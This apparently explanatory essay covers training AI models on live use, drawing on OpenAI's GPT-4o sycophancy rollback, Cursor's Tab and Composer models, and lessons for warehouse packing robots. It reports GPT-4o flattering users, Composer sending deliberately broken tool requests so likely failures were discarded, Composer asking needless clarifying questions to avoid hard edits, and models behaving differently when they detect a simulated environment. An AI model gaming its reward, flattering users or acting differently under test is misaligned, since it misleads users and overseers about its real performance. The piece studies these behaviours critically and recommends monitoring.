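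The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measurements were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

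The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. The new reward and the trial were both based on what users liked, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Only the expert testers gave a warning, and OpenAI had no rule that let a vague warning outweigh good numbers.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the model's flattery clear, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was much faster than Waymo's repair, partly because OpenAI could return to a version it knew well. However, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the rollback didn't help those who had already acted on bad advice.

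OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to stop a release, even when the measurements look good, and to let some users try new versions early. The update made the product worse, but the ratings still had some value. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model had already had five major updates since its launch, and a company that updates a model so infrequently has time to add a test for sycophancy before the next update.

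### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has trained two of its models on data from live use, with far less time between updates. The first, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Cursor wrote that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours.

The basic reward is easy to follow. As an illustration, Cursor gives 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

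0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training teaches the model to make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) shows that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Almost all of the improvement came from interrupting people less, which is a real benefit when someone is trying to concentrate.

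The second model, Composer, is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model, runs the new version through its tests and releases it if the results are good. Cursor says one cycle takes about five hours. In trials that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, its edits stayed in the programmers' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

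These gains are small, but they are among the clearest published evidence that training on live use improves a product. Detecting gains this small takes a lot of data. If one answer in ten draws a dissatisfied reply, and the 3.13% is relative to that rate, Cursor would need about 142,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A busy software company can collect these quickly, but one packing arm making 60 attempts an hour, day and night, would need more than six months in total to make as many attempts with each version.

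One technical reason for the short cycle is that reinforcement learning usually works better when the version being trained also produced the data, which researchers call *on-policy* training. If Cursor tested each version for a week before releasing it, users would be reacting to a version a week behind the one in training. Longer testing would therefore make the learning less efficient as well as slower.

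Composer also learned to exploit its reward. To read a file or run a command, the model has to send the editor a correctly formatted request. Cursor's training system originally discarded any attempt that contained a broken request. Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, trying scores −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a broken request. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

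The other trick, which looked more like good behavior, was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Composer began doing this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and Composer was editing less and less. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

This habit of asking questions instead of making hard edits could even have improved one of Cursor's measures, the share of edits that stay in the code. Suppose 80 of 100 edits are easy and 90% of them stay, while 20 are hard and only half of them stay, for an overall rate of 82%. If the model asks questions instead of making the 20 hard edits, the rate rises to 90%, although the programmers get less done. Cursor therefore needs to measure how often the model edits as well as how long its edits last.

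Cursor's monitoring found both tricks after training on live use had produced them, so its tests had not prevented them. The company argues that such behavior is easier to notice with real users than in a simulator, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Its research lead, Federico Cassano, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one. Both are good reasons to monitor a system in use and to distrust the tests it passed before release.

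### What carries over to factories

For a packing arm, the most useful lesson from OpenAI and Cursor is to test something that the reward doesn't measure. If a barcode scan and a fast cycle count as success in training, an arm that has learned to throw goods into the box will pass a release test based on the same two measures. The operator could have a person open a random sample of boxes packed by each new version and look for damage. Customers' returns would eventually reveal the same problem, but they would take much longer to arrive than a dissatisfied message takes to reach Cursor.

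Developers should also check which attempts never reach the training data. Suppose a supplier discards every attempt in which the arm calls for remote help, because the helper's movements make the outcome hard to score. The arm could then learn to call for help whenever it sees a glass bottle, just as Composer learned to send broken requests. Its recorded success rate would rise while the remote staff did more of the work. The supplier can avoid this by penalizing calls for help during training.

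Waymo's fault came from new predictions that interacted badly with an old rule, and many factory robots also combine learned models with older software. Nomagic, for example, has to test its learned model together with the older software around it after each update, even if the older software hasn't changed. A new policy that moves a bag in an unusual way might trigger an old recovery routine at the wrong moment.

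It is harder to say whether a factory would find such a fault as quickly. One advantage of a warehouse over a road is that the same people work near the arm every day and may notice if it starts moving strangely after an update. OpenAI's experience suggests letting them put a release on hold before they can explain exactly what is wrong. The warehouse can also switch the arm off immediately, whereas the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stop.

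Outsiders, however, would see much less. The Austin district had its own cameras on all 519 of its buses and gave its videos to the press. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded violations are probably a small part of the total, because many places have no such cameras. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations, which could mean that the cars committed fewer violations there or that nobody recorded the violations. Inside a factory, the cameras usually belong to the supplier or the customer, and both may prefer to keep a problem quiet. A customer that wants independent evidence needs to keep its own recordings rather than rely only on the supplier's logs.

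A factory should be more cautious about copying Cursor's speed than any other part of its method. A bad update to Cursor does limited harm, because a broken request wastes a programmer's time and the programmer can undo a bad edit. To make 30,000 test attempts within a five-hour cycle, a robot company would need a hundred arms testing continuously, which would leave no time for collecting data or training. The company could still use live data at a slower pace, and send urgent repairs through a shorter process that tests the particular fault. As the Waymo case shows, it should then count how often the robot meets the situation that caused the fault, so that the customer can tell whether the repair worked or the situation rarely came up.
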